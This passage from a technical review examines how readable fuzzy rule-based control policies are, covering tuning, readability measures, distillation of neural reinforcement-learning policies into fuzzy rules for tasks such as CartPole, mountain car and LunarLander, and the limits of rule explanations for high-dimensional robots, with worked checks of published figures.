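Designers can also repair the sets after training. Magne Setnes and colleagues proposed merging sets that are nearly the same, a step that returns in methods for distilling neural policies into rules. Casillas and colleagues give a standard measure of similarity for two sets A and B:

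similarity = sum over all values of the smaller degree / sum over all values of the larger degree

Suppose that at four test speeds A has degrees of 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 0.5, and B has 0.1, 0.7, 1 and 0.6. The similarity is 2.3 / 2.6, or 0.88, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 would replace both with one set. It would also delete conditions whose set is close to 1 everywhere. If two rules then have the same antecedent, the program merges them too. When near-duplicate rules have consequents of +50 and −48, this can leave a single rule with a consequent near +1, which loses any real variation the two rules captured.

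Merging makes the sets distinct but doesn't make them match the meanings of their labels. Another repair, linguistic approximation, describes each tuned set with the closest available phrase, such as "more or less high". Casillas and colleagues note that this loses some accuracy because the phrase only roughly matches the set.

### What the measures leave out

A designer can run a search that scores each candidate on both accuracy and readability, instead of fixing the constraints in advance. Improving one usually worsens the other, so these searches return a range of solutions rather than a single best one, as *A Review on the Interpretability-Accuracy Trade-Off* explains. The result depends on how the program measures readability. *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorts the measures by whether they concern complexity or meaning,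 and whether they apply to the rules or to the fuzzy sets. The last column below applies this scheme to the kinds of damage described above.

| Aspect | Typical measures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the rules | Number of rules and of conditions | Everything that tuning changes inside a rule |
| Complexity of the sets | Number of inputs and of sets | Whether any word fits the sets |
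| Meaning of the rules | Consistency; number of rules that fire together | Whether the labels fit; how the weight divides among the rules |
| Meaning of the sets | Coverage, distinctness, peaks at 1, degrees that sum to 1 | Consequents, rule weights, and well-shaped sets in the wrong place |

Complexity measures are by far the most common, probably because they only require counting. Tuning the pole controller's curves and forces doesn't change its score on any of them. Consistency is a better measure because it requires rules with similar antecedents to have similar consequents, so two such rules could not have consequents of +50 and −48. But Gacto and colleagues found no widely accepted measure of meaning for either rules or sets. Only six of the 45 entries in their chronological summary of the field involve control.

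Gacto and colleagues also developed an index, GM3M, that measures how much tuning has changed the sets. It is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three scores, for each set's displacement, its change in shape and the overlap between its old and new areas. One very bad score therefore lowers the index sharply even if the other two are good. GM3M would register the 4-degree shift that the constraints miss. However, it needs trustworthy starting sets, which an expert can supply, so it isn't suited to sets that started from random values.

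### Fuzzy policies in deep reinforcement learning

Zander and colleagues trained fuzzy policies in two ways that affect the labels very differently. The first was for Asteroid Smasher, a video game in which the policy steers a spaceship and fires its weapons. They wrote the rules and sets by hand and let the program tune only the consequents. The program made several copies of the policy with slightly altered consequents, played a scenario with each, and moved the current policy a little towards the copy that scored best. Performance improved slightly, and the policy won a 2022 competition for explainable fuzzy AI. The labels kept their original meaning because the training could not change the sets.

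The second was an ANFIS policy for CartPole, a simulated pole on a cart with four inputs and two actions. It balanced the pole about as well as an ordinary neural network trained the same way, and sometimes learned faster. But the four inputs first pass through a neural network with layers of 128 and 127 units, and the fuzzy sets apply to its outputs. Based on the layer sizes, this network contains about 17,000 of the policy's 17,407 parameters.

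Nobody can attach a label like "leaning right" to a fuzzy set over such a mixture of inputs. Zander and colleagues admit that they "cannot see exactly what inputs the rules are related to". They note that, after training, some curves for moving left had shifted left and some for moving right had shifted right, and they connect these shifts with the direction in which the pole falls. This is a guess, because the horizontal axis has no physical meaning. An auditor of this policy would still have to interpret nearly all of the original neural network, as well as the fuzzy rules at the end of it.

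In *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Shankar, Louw and Cohen (2025) kept this design but trained it with proximal policy optimisation, which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limits how far each update can change the policy. All four training runs reached the maximum score of 500 within 20,000 to 40,000 updates. Two wavered around 50,000 updates, but all four were at the maximum by 100,000. The earlier ANFIS policies had been unstable.

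This is good evidence about training, though only on one easy task. Shankar and colleagues present their method as a way to train explainable agents, but they didn't measure readability or print any rules. They leave it to future work to identify the rules behind an action, using tools made for explaining black-box models.

### Penalising complexity during training

The fullest recent attempt to build readability into training is KANFIS, which Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *KANFIS*, tested on prediction and classification but not on control. It adds up the degrees of a rule's conditions instead of multiplying them, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of inputs instead of exponentially. The training error includes two penalties. One is for rules that fire in similar patterns across the data, which should also discourage cancelling pairs. The other concerns a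 number between 0 and 1, the mask, that controls how much each input counts in each rule:

penalty = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), where p is the mask

Yong and colleagues intend this penalty to shorten the rules, ideally to two or three conditions. It is zero when an input's mask is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each mask towards either dropping the input or keeping it fully. But a rule that keeps every input with a mask of 1 also has zero penalty, so the formula alone doesn't favour short rules.

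In practice, the penalties shortened the rules. Without them, rules tended to use every available input. The largest reduction was 63.94%, on Spambase, a collection of emails described by 57 features, which still left about 21 conditions per rule.

Penalties that shortened the rules moderately did little harm to accuracy on these datasets, but stronger ones sometimes reduced it considerably. In predicting a power plant's output, the typical error was 4.19 with weak penalties, 4.12 with normal ones and 4.23 with strong ones. On breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 99.1% with normal penalties to 94.7% with strong ones, which would be six mistakes instead of one among 114 cases. Yong and colleagues measured readability by counting inputs per rule and compared some of the learned rules with the scientific literature, but they didn't test the rules on readers.

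The printed rules show how much a count can miss. One power-plant rule has the antecedent "V is LOW & RH is LOW", where V is the exhaust vacuum and RH the relative humidity. Its contribution to the predicted output is

0.2038 × (2.31 × degree of "V is LOW" + 1.61 × degree of "RH is LOW")

The formula adds the terms joined by "&", so the rule doesn't require both conditions as an AND would. If the vacuum is fully low and the humidity isn't low at all, the rule still makes 59% of its maximum contribution, whereas multiplying the terms would reduce its contribution to zero.

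Adding also limits what the rules can express. In the single-layer version, which Yong and colleagues say is often enough, the output is a sum of curves, one for each input. Such a sum can't approximate even the product of two inputs, because when both range from 0 to 1, it is wrong by at least 0.25 at one of the four corners. The paper's appendix nevertheless offers a proof that this version can approximate any continuous function. Stacking layers removes the limit, but the later rules then apply to intermediate numbers that have no obvious meaning.

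A rule from the medical dataset has the antecedent "Age is HIGH" and contributes to the score for high risk. The explanation beside it is that advanced age increases cardiovascular risk. But in the printed formula the rule's coefficient is −0.3013, so it lowers the high-risk score as the patient's age becomes "higher", the opposite of what a reader would expect from the words. The rule could still make high risk relatively more likely if it lowered the scores for low and medium risk even more, but the published table gives the formula for only one class.

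## Extracting fuzzy rules from a neural policy

A designer who struggles to train a readable fuzzy policy directly can train an ordinary neural network and then fit a small set of rules to its behaviour. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the network the teacher and the rules the student. The rules can then replace the network as the controller, or they can serve as a surrogate, a readable imitation of a network that stays in control. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its actions match the network's.

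Fuzzy rules are an unusual choice of student model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 34 works on surrogates, of which 17 use decision trees and only two use rules of any kind.

### How distillation works

In the simplest version, the teacher controls the machine while a program records each state and action. The student then learns to predict the actions from the states. For the pole, one record might pair a lean of 4 degrees and a swing of 10 degrees per second with a push of 3. Because the teacher's action serves as the target, training can use the same adjustments as ANFIS and is much easier than learning from rewards.

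The records contain only states the teacher reaches, which is a weakness. If a small mistake by the student lets the pole lean 9 degrees, which never happens under a good teacher, the student has no example of how to recover. Gevaert and colleagues therefore let the student control the machine during training, with an occasional random action, and record what the teacher would have done in each state.

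Their teachers use Q-learning, so they score each available action by its predicted future reward. The scores are often close even when the choice matters. If two actions score 10.0 and 10.2, a softmax gives them probabilities of 45% and 55%. Gevaert and colleagues first divide the teacher's scores by 0.1, which changes the probabilities to 12% and 88% and gives the student a clearer target.

The program creates the starting rules by clustering. It joins each recorded state to the teacher's scores for that state, so a cluster contains similar states that call for similar actions. The cluster's spread on each input sets the widths of the fuzzy sets.

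Each condition also has an importance between 0 and 1, and the program raises the condition's degree to that power before multiplying. A condition that holds to degree 0.1 counts as 0.85 if its importance is 0.07, so it hardly affects the rule. A penalty keeps the importances low during training. Afterwards, the program merges fuzzy sets that are more than 95% similar and deletes conditions with an importance below 0.01.

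### Two rules for a car, six for a lander

Gevaert and colleagues tried this in 2022 on three standard simulated tasks, with 50 runs each. Two rules were enough for CartPole and mountain car. That is the minimum, since a single rule with constant scores would always choose the same action. The students learned CartPole within about ten episodes and mountain car within about five. Fuzzy controllers of the same size trained directly with Q-learning failed on all three tasks, and doubling or tripling the number of rules did not help.

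The mountain car policy uses only the car's velocity and is small enough to show in full:

| Condition | Push left | No push | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is moving left | 4.61 | 0.47 | −9.53 |
| The car is moving right | −0.42 | −0.50 | 2.62 |

The program named the two fuzzy sets A1_0 and A1_1. The table's wording is based on Gevaert and colleagues' description of the policy as amplifying the car's current velocity.

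The controller averages each action's scores, weighted by firing strength, and takes the action with the highest result. An auditor can prove from the table that it never chooses "no push", because "push left" scores higher in both rows. The controller switches to pushing left once the first rule has more than 18% of the weight, not the half that a reader would probably expect, because that rule's scores are so much larger.

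The scores are also easy to misread. Gevaert and colleagues call them Q-values, but each step in mountain car subtracts a point, so a real prediction of future reward would be negative. Training depends only on the differences between scores, so their absolute values have no meaning.

In CartPole, the program deleted every condition on the cart's speed and gave nearly all the importance to the speed of the pole's tip. This proves that the student doesn't use the cart's speed, though the teacher may still use it.

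LunarLander, where the task is to land a small spacecraft on a pad, was harder. The controller receives the spacecraft's position, velocities, angle and turning speed, plus two inputs that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The leg inputs take only the values 0 and 1, which produced degenerate fuzzy sets, and ignoring these inputs gave the best results. Without them, four rules matched the teacher in about half of the runs, and six did so more consistently.

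Four rules with six inputs contain 88 numbers before any merging or deletion. Gevaert and colleagues could tell that vertical speed and turning speed mattered most, but wrote that they could not "easily and intuitively summarize the entire policy". A student without the leg switches also can't show how the teacher reacts to touching down, which an auditor would care about.

### Sixteen rules or four

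*Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (Araballi, Khan and Mohan, 2026) uses a version of LunarLander with continuous actions. The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side boosters. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, or about 4,900 parameters, trained with proximal policy optimisation. Its flights supplied 5,000 pairs of states and actions, equal to 100 seconds of flying at the simulator's 50 steps per second.

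K-means clustering divides the states into regions, one per rule. The fuzzy sets are either Gaussian or triangular, and a triangle reaches zero 1.5 standard deviations from its centre. Each rule then gets a linear formula for each of the two actions by ridge regression, which is ordinary line fitting with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises

sum over recorded states of firing strength × (teacher's action − rule's action)² + 0.1 × sum of squared coefficients

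The program fits each rule separately to the states where that rule fires, so it uses the local error that Yen and Gillespie recommended. This error discourages consequents that cancel each other out.

| Student | Matching actions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 16 leaves | 60.1% | 0.0074 |
| 16 rules, Gaussian sets | 81.4% | 0.0037 |
| 16 rules, triangular sets | 81.5% | 0.0053 |
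| 8 rules, triangular sets | 95.8% | 0.0012 |
| Small neural network | 96.8% | 0.0016 |
| 4 rules, triangular sets | 97.8% | 0.0007 |

Araballi and colleagues don't state how close two continuous actions must be to count as matching, so the percentages are useful only for comparing students within the study. The comparison with the tree also favours the rules, because the 16 rules contain 544 numbers and the tree contains 62. Each leaf holds two constants, while each rule holds 18 coefficients and two numbers for each of its eight conditions. Trees can do well with the right inputs. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) added one feature based on the physics of an inverted pendulum, and a shallow tree then performed as well as its neural teacher.

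To compare whole flights, Araballi and colleagues started the teacher and each student from the same ten states and measured the distance between their paths with dynamic time warping, which allows one flight to run slightly ahead of the other. The average distance was 1.05 for the 16 triangular rules, 0.87 for the Gaussian rules and 1.32 for the tree. They report no landing scores for the students, so it is unclear whether a lander flown by the rules would land safely.

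### Three measures of a good explanation

The study also proposes three measures of how well a rule base explains a policy. Fuzzy Rule Activation Density (FRAD) concerns how the weight divides among the rules in one state:

FRAD = sum over all rules of (normalised firing strength)²

FRAD is 1 when a single rule fires and 1/N when N rules fire equally. In the pole example, with weights of 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42, it is 0.30. Dividing 1 by FRAD gives the effective number of rules behind the decision, here about 3.3. Over the lander's flights, FRAD averaged 0.814 with 16 triangular rules and 0.723 with 16 Gaussian ones. Araballi and colleagues recommend triangular sets for policies that people will review.

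FRAD is worth reporting next to a trace because it shows how risky it would be to read only the strongest rule. Soft decision trees, another kind of student, illustrate the possible loss, since they average the outputs of all their leaves much as a fuzzy system averages its rules. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) found that the full average explained 56% of the variation in the teacher's actions. Using only the leaf with the most weight explained 27%, less than an ordinary tree with four leaves.

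A high FRAD doesn't show that the leading rule fits the state, because saturation can give nearly all the weight to a rule whose conditions hardly hold.

One of the study's own examples doesn't match its formula. This check and those that follow are fresh calculations from the published numbers, not results that Araballi and colleagues report. For a sample state, they give two rules firing at about 0.7 and 0.28 and a FRAD of 0.89. Normalising and squaring those strengths gives

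(0.7 / 0.98)² + (0.28 / 0.98)² = 0.51 + 0.08 = 0.59

A FRAD of 0.89 would need weights of about 0.94 and 0.06. The error may be confined to this example, but an auditor who read only the first rule would be ignoring 29% of the weight instead of 6%.

Fuzzy Set Coverage (FSC) is supposed to reveal states that the vocabulary doesn't cover. For each input, it takes the value's highest degree of membership in any rule's fuzzy set, then averages over the inputs and states. The triangular rules scored 0.933, and Araballi and colleagues conclude that the student doesn't rely on unsafe extrapolation.

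FSC can be perfect even when no rule fires, because the best set for each input can come from a different rule. Suppose one rule covers a lander that is on the left and low, and another covers one that is on the right and high. A lander on the left and high belongs fully to "left" in the first rule and fully to "high" in the second, so FSC is 1. But with triangular sets, both rules may fail to fire. The coverage measure of Destercke and colleagues would detect this gap because it applies to whole rules.

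Action Space Granularity (ASG) is the variance of the constant terms in the rules' formulas, and a high value is meant to show that the rules represent different actions. But the constant term is a rule's output when every input is zero, which for the lander means sitting motionless on the pad. Most rules apply somewhere else. Consider two rules with one input x:

- near x = 1: action = 5 − 5x
- near x = −1: action = −5 − 5x

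Each rule gives an action of 0 at its own centre, but the constants are 5 and −5, so the ASG is 25. If both rules were "action = −5x", the ASG would be 0, even though one rule would give −5 at its centre and the other +5.

### Checking the printed rules

Araballi and colleagues print four of their 16 rules as evidence that people can audit them. They chose the 16-rule student, although the four-rule student imitated the teacher far better. They describe the side thrust in three of the printed rules as a push to the right. These descriptions can be checked against Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation and the simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, which show what each thrust value would do to an upright lander (the code is from a slightly older version, but both describe the same controls).

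| Side thrust | Araballi and colleagues' description | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| +0.71 | Strong rightward correction | Pushes right |
| −1.74 | Aggressive rightward correction | Cut to −1, pushes left at full power |
| −0.08 | Small rightward correction | None, because the boosters don't fire between −0.5 and 0.5 |

The middle one is the most serious. The rule applies when the lander is far to the left. A full push to the left would then send it off the screen, the outcome that Araballi and colleagues believe the rule prevents.

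The description may still be right, because the printed numbers seem to be incomplete. Each rule's action is a constant plus a multiple of every input, but the paper prints only one number per action. If that number is the constant, the other terms could reverse its effect. For example, the −1.74 rule is centred at a horizontal position of −0.76 and a height of 3.04. Coefficients of −1 for position and 0.5 for height would add 0.76 and 1.52, making the thrust +0.54, a push to the right. Without the coefficients, a reader can't tell which way the lander goes.

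Conditions are also missing from the printed rules. In the method, every rule has a fuzzy set for every input and multiplies all the membership degrees, but one rule is printed as "IF the angle is positive" (centred at about 0.20 radians, or 11 degrees) "THEN main engine −0.37". Any negative value turns the main engine off completely. Taken literally, the rule would cut the engine of a tilted lander even when it was falling fast and close to the ground. Araballi and colleagues write that an expert would immediately flag such a rule and that their own rules include none. The unprinted conditions may well confine the rule to safe states, in which case an auditor needs to see them.

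Some of the heights are odd too. The −1.74 rule is centred at a height of 3.04, but Gymnasium gives 2.5 as the upper bound for this input, and the constants in the source code put the lander's starting height at about 1.4. Perhaps the numbers are on a rescaled axis, or the teacher sometimes flew well above its starting point. The sample state in the FRAD example has a height of 1.5, yet the explanation for the leading rule is "hovering near target".

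This shows that the IF-THEN format gives little protection against a wrong explanation, since someone who reads only the words cannot see the signs, the units or the missing terms. The student may still imitate the teacher well.

### Four modes or one straight line

Araballi and colleagues were surprised that four rules beat 16, and they suggest that the teacher's strategy consists of a few dominant modes. A simpler explanation is that the teacher is nearly linear on these flights.

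If the teacher's action were exactly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, every rule would learn that same formula, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty. A weighted average of identical formulas is the same formula, so the student would match the teacher wherever any rule fired, and the IF parts would have no effect on the action. An auditor who took the four regions for four strategies would be mistaken, because the same formula would apply in all of them.

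This would also help explain why more rules did worse. The ridge penalty stays the same for every rule, but each rule is fitted to fewer states as the number of rules grows. With 16 rules, the penalty may have flattened the slopes that made the four rules accurate. Gaps between triangular sets probably aren't the main cause, because Gaussian sets have no such gaps and matched just as few actions.

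*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) distilled deep networks into linear student policies that performed nearly as well as their teachers on modified versions of the inverted pendulum and mountain car. Those tasks are easier than landing a spacecraft, so the lander's teacher could still be more complicated.

The study doesn't include a student with one rule, which is plain linear regression. Comparing against one would largely settle whether four rules are needed. Printing the four formulas side by side would also help. If their coefficients are nearly the same, the auditor should get a single formula instead.

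### Explaining a network or replacing it

Araballi and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the rules to find unsafe logic, prove safety properties, override faulty rules and certify the policy. Most of these uses depend on whether the rules or the network controls the lander.

If the network flies the vehicle, the auditor has to consider the actions where the surrogate doesn't match the network. At 81.5% fidelity and 50 steps per second, about nine occur every second. They may be harmless differences spread over the whole flight, or they may fall where they matter most. For example, if the final approach makes up 5% of the recorded steps, a surrogate with 97.8% fidelity could differ from the network in 44% of those steps and match it everywhere else.

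An average error doesn't show the consequences of a disagreement either. In this simulator, the main engine is off below 0 and runs at half power or more above it. If the network outputs −0.02 and the surrogate outputs +0.02, they differ by only 0.04, but the network leaves the engine off while the surrogate runs it at 51%. Side thrust outputs of −0.4 and +0.4 are much further apart but have the same effect, because neither fires a booster.

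States absent from the recorded flights are a bigger problem. If a leg sensor sticks, the network may do something bizarre that no recorded flight contains. The surrogate will usually still produce an action, extrapolated from the network's normal behaviour. That action will probably look sensible, so the auditor will have no reason to suspect that the network does something different.

Proofs about the surrogate and corrections to it don't automatically carry over to the network. Showing that the surrogate never exceeds some thrust proves nothing about the network unless someone also bounds the difference between the two in every relevant state. A small average error doesn't provide that bound. Editing a rule changes only the surrogate, so to correct the machine, an engineer would have to retrain the network and then distil it again.

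When the rules replace the network, these gaps disappear because the rules produce the actions. Disagreement with the original network no longer hides any of the controller's behavior, so the audit can focus on whether the rules perform the task well. *ORCAID* (2026), a method that turns continuous-action policies into IF-THEN rules, assesses task performance separately from closeness to the original network, which is sensible because rules can do well on one and poorly on the other.

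Bruninx and colleagues trained a network to adjust an offshore wind farm's output to help balance the Belgian grid, then distilled it into a simpler student model, a sum of curves and two-input charts. The student explained only 57% of the variation in the network's actions, which would make it a poor surrogate, but it cut the costs of deviating from the farm's trading schedule by 82%, compared with 93% for the network. These figures come from a simulator that uses real grid and turbine data, not from a trial on a working farm.

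The team could also correct the student directly. One term in an earlier version kept pushing it in the direction of an error in the power forecast, whatever the grid needed. Experts couldn't justify this, so the team replaced the term with one that responds only when the farm is deliberately holding back power. The cleaned-up model, which has fewer terms, cost €0.58 per megawatt in each 15-minute period, compared with €0.36 for the full version and €3.22 with no control. The extra €0.22 may be reasonable for a controller that people have to defend to a grid operator.

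How the student should learn depends on its purpose. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that most distillation methods only minimise the distance between the two policies' behaviour. Bruninx and colleagues instead gave more weight to actions with more money at stake, which lowered costs by nearly 8%. Dispoto and colleagues favour actions that make a large difference to future reward, which improved the average score on the pendulum and made it steadier. Both ideas are sound for a replacement but carry a risk for a surrogate, because the student may smooth over odd behaviour in states where the choice of action seldom affects the reward, and an auditor may want to know about that behaviour.

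### Explanations at several scales

If the network has to stay in control, a designer can fit separate surrogates to smaller regions instead of one to the whole range of states. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, do this for any controller that a program can query. They distinguish four scales: a single state, the neighbourhood of a state, a larger region, and the whole range of states. At every scale except the single state, the program samples states, records the controller's actions and fits a TSK system with a full grid of rules.

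A "decision score" summarises each rule, which avoids the problem of unprinted coefficients. The score is the average output over the sampled states, weighted by how strongly the rule fires in each. Unlike a constant term, it describes what happens where the rule applies. The salience of an input is its average coefficient across the rules, also weighted by firing strength.

Yin and colleagues first tested their explainers on an inverted pendulum with two inputs and a controller that was itself a fuzzy system, which they treated as a black box. They fitted them around 50 starting states, then measured the error in the force at nearby states and the error in the pendulum's angle over a whole run when the explainer took over from the controller.

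| Explainer | Error in force | Error in angle over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range of states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Neighbourhood only | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Neighbourhood, then refined with data from the whole range | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| The same, then refined on simulated runs | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Fitting the neighbourhood made the force about 20 times more accurate but didn't improve the run, because the pendulum soon leaves it. Adding data from elsewhere improved the run considerably, although the nearby forces became slightly less accurate. A fidelity score for individual actions can therefore be a poor measure of whether two controllers behave alike over time. The last refinement compares the two runs directly, but it requires a model of how the machine moves.

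The explainers for larger regions were even more accurate, with a force error of 1.6, but they are harder to read. Each of their nine rules mixes the outputs of ten neighbourhood explainers, which have nine rules each, and the reader sees only the average result.

The second test used a Turtlebot, a wheeled robot, which drove to a target past three obstacles, controlled by a graph neural network with 14 inputs. Yin and colleagues replaced the inputs with five features a person would recognise, such as the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle. The local fuzzy explainers captured 74% to 80% of the variation in the output, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME, a standard method that fits a linear model around one state.

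The output that Yin and colleagues explain is the absolute difference in speed between the two wheels, so it measures how sharply the robot turns but not which way. A robot that swerved into an obstacle would get the same explanation as one that swerved around it. They illustrate the method with an imagined engineer who wants to know whether a sudden turn is reasonable, but the explanation omits the direction of the turn, which is what the engineer most needs to know.

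Their rules for the phase in which the robot passes an obstacle fit into a small table of turning strengths:

| | Obstacle ahead | Obstacle at a medium angle | Obstacle at a large angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ahead | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.290 |
| Target at a medium angle | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Target at a large angle | 0.246 | 0.195 | 0.217 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the robot consistently turns harder the closer the obstacle is to its path, but two of the six steps between adjacent columns in the table go the other way. With the target ahead, the robot turns slightly less for an obstacle straight in front of it than for one at a medium angle. The difference is small and may come from the explainer's error rather than the robot. The framework also uses a language model to turn the rules into a report for people who don't want to read the rules themselves. That report attributes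 the three strongest turns to a conflict between the target and an obstacle on the same path, and omits the reversal.

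## Where the rules stop explaining high-dimensional robots

The Turtlebot's rules described one number, how sharply the robot turns. A walking robot needs a command for every joint many times a second, and one bad command can make it fall. Rules that explain the controller for a pole or a lander fairly well may explain much less about a walking robot's controller.

Part of the difficulty is size. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) trained policies for several simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) built a controller for a mobile robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner.

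| Task | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 |
| Ant, in the version Akrour and colleagues used | 28 | 8 |
| Mobile robot of Qin and Zhao | 94 | 2 |
| Gymnasium's humanoid | 348 | 17 |

Other changes matter as much as the counts. The outputs depend on each other because joints in the same leg move the same foot. A torque that swings a leg through the air pushes the whole body once the foot is on the ground. None of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs directly measures whether a foot is touching the ground. A gait takes many time steps, so nobody can see it in a single action. A robot with a camera also receives thousands of pixel values, none of which means much alone.

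A rule can fail to explain a high-dimensional robot's behaviour for four reasons. Its inputs may have no everyday meaning, or it may have more conditions than a reader can keep in mind. The commands it sends to the robot's joints may make sense only when read together. The behaviour may also come from the feedback loop between the controller and the robot's body, so that no rule describes it. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

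### Inputs with no everyday meaning

In their 2025 work on learning rules by gradient descent, Hostetter and Chi trained fuzzy controllers to play seven scenarios of the video game DOOM from the screen image. The player must shoot monsters, dodge fireballs or collect medical kits. Each shrunken image has 84 × 84 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 21,168 numbers. A rule about one pixel would be nearly useless, because a monster can appear anywhere on the screen. A convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns, therefore reduces the image to 1,600 features, and the fuzzy rules apply to those.

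Fuzzy controllers of this kind can play well. In pistol practice, the best one scored 86.6 on average, compared with 85.4 for an ordinary neural network, but in rocket-launcher practice it scored 37.2 against 58.4. The best controllers had between 64 and 256 rules, and a rule that tested every feature would have 1,600 conditions. Each condition amounts to something like "feature 812 is high", and nothing in the training ties feature 812 to a monster, a wall or anything else with a name.

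Hostetter and Chi also tried replacing the softmax with a function that sets the weight of very weak rules to exactly zero. The best controllers in three of the seven scenarios used this function. An auditor tracing an action could then ignore most of the rules, but would still not know what the remaining ones refer to.

The ANFIS policies for CartPole had the same problem, but their designers had a choice because the four inputs already had names. When the input is a camera image, someone first has to build a component that turns pixels into quantities such as "distance to the nearest monster", and the rules are only as trustworthy as that component.

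Laser scans fall in between. Each of the 90 distances that Qin and Zhao's robot receives has a clear meaning, but a doorway or a chair leg shows up as a pattern across neighbouring beams, and a list of separate conditions describes such patterns badly.

### Conditions too long to hold in mind

Rules can also be impossible to follow even when every input has a name. In *Latent Space Encoding for Interpretable Fuzzy Logic Rules*, Hostetter and Chi used simulated data from the Puma 560, an industrial robot arm. Their rules predict one number from inputs such as joint positions and link lengths. The rules don't control the arm, so this tests fuzzy modelling with many inputs rather than a policy.

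To avoid creating a rule for almost every data point, the program first trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the inputs into a few numbers and then reconstructs the inputs from them. It divides the range of each compressed number into fuzzy sets and adds a rule whenever a data point falls into a combination of sets that no earlier point has used. It writes each rule in terms of the original inputs, so the reader never sees the compressed numbers.

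With 32 noisy inputs and two compressed numbers, this method produced between 9 and 16 rules. An older clustering method produced 4,888, about one for each training example. But every rule still has a condition for each input, so even nine rules contain 288 conditions. Hostetter and Chi acknowledge that the rules need fewer conditions and should be easier to read. They judged interpretability by counting the rules and did not print any of them.

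A rule made this way is also closer to an example than to a description, because its antecedent records the first data point that reached a new compressed combination. Later points with the same combination add no rule, even if their original inputs look quite different. The rule count still grows exponentially as compressed numbers are added. In a version of the task with eight inputs, one compressed number gave 3.5 rules on average, two gave 11, three gave 39 and four gave 106, while the average error stayed between 0.059 and 0.071.

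To interpret a rule's consequent, the reader also needs to know what the output represents. In the paper's abstract, it is the acceleration of one of the arm's links, but in the description of the experiment, it is the distance from the end of the arm to a target.

Akrour and colleagues show a long condition as a picture of the robot, which a person can take in much faster than 28 conditions. Each of their rules has the form "IF the state is close to this example THEN do this", where the example is a posture the robot reached during training.

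The arithmetic is almost that of a TSK system with constant consequents:

strength of a rule = c × exp(−τ × squared distance from the state to the example)

action = sum of (strength × the rule's action) / (1 + sum of strengths)

The learned rule weight is c, and τ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance. The extra 1 in the second formula acts as a default rule that always has a strength of 1 and applies no torque. If one rule has a strength of 1.5 and all the others are too far away to count, the robot applies 1.5 / 2.5 = 60% of that rule's action. If the state is unlike every example, the default rule gets nearly all the weight. A program can use this to raise an alarm, whereas ordinary normalised Gaussian rules provide no such signal.

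During training, the program repeatedly tries replacing some examples with states the robot recently visited. It looks for examples that are spread out and rejects any replacement that would change the policy too much at once. Gradient descent adjusts the actions and rule weights.

The Ant robot learned to walk using a policy with ten examples. That policy has 378 parameters, while the neural network it was compared with has 6,544. Across seven tasks, four with locomotion robots and three easier ones, the policies with the most examples beat one standard neural method on five tasks and the other on two. Both neural methods did better on every task than the policies with the fewest examples, which are the easiest to inspect. Walker2D, a two-legged robot, learned to stay upright but not to walk, even with 40 examples.

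Akrour and colleagues interpreted a policy by putting the robot into each rule's example posture, applying that rule's action for five time steps and watching the animation. For a one-legged hopping robot, they identified one rule that pushes off, one that turns the ankle to level the foot, and one that handles the landing. During a run, the policy cycled through these rules in that order. The animations simplify the policy a little, because in operation it always mixes in the default rule and usually some others.

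The hopping robot relied on only three of its ten rules, and HalfCheetah on four. Yet when training started with that few rules, the robots could at best stand. Akrour and colleagues therefore selected the important rules by hand before explaining them. They did all the interpretation themselves, so it remains unclear whether someone who had never worked with the robots would interpret the animations the same way.

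The paper's most useful experiment for an auditor compares two ways of choosing the example postures. The alternative to the original method kept the same formula but let gradient descent move the postures freely. With an extra constraint to keep the robot exploring, at least one of two standard training methods then did better than the original method on each locomotion robot. But some of the postures had become impossible, with parts of the robot passing through each other, and the animations bore no visible relation to how the robot moved. The resulting rules were unreadable, even though they had the same IF-THEN form as the readable rules from the original method.

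### Joint commands that make sense only together

Suppose a leg hangs straight down and its thigh and shin are equally long. Turning the thigh forward by 30 degrees swings the foot forward by half the leg's length. Bending the knee backward by 60 degrees swings the foot backward by 43% of the leg's length. Doing both lifts the foot straight up by 13% of the leg's length. Someone who reads only one of these commands would expect a step forward from the hip or a step back from the knee.

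A rule with six or twelve outputs contains many such combinations. Most distillation methods fit a separate model to each joint, which makes the combinations harder to see. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, used this approach for a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. They trained a neural teacher for each of four gaits (walking, trotting, pacing and bounding), using about 205 hours of simulated experience per gait. Each student learned from ten minutes of experience. At first the teacher took every action, then the student gradually took over until the teacher acted only once every eight steps.

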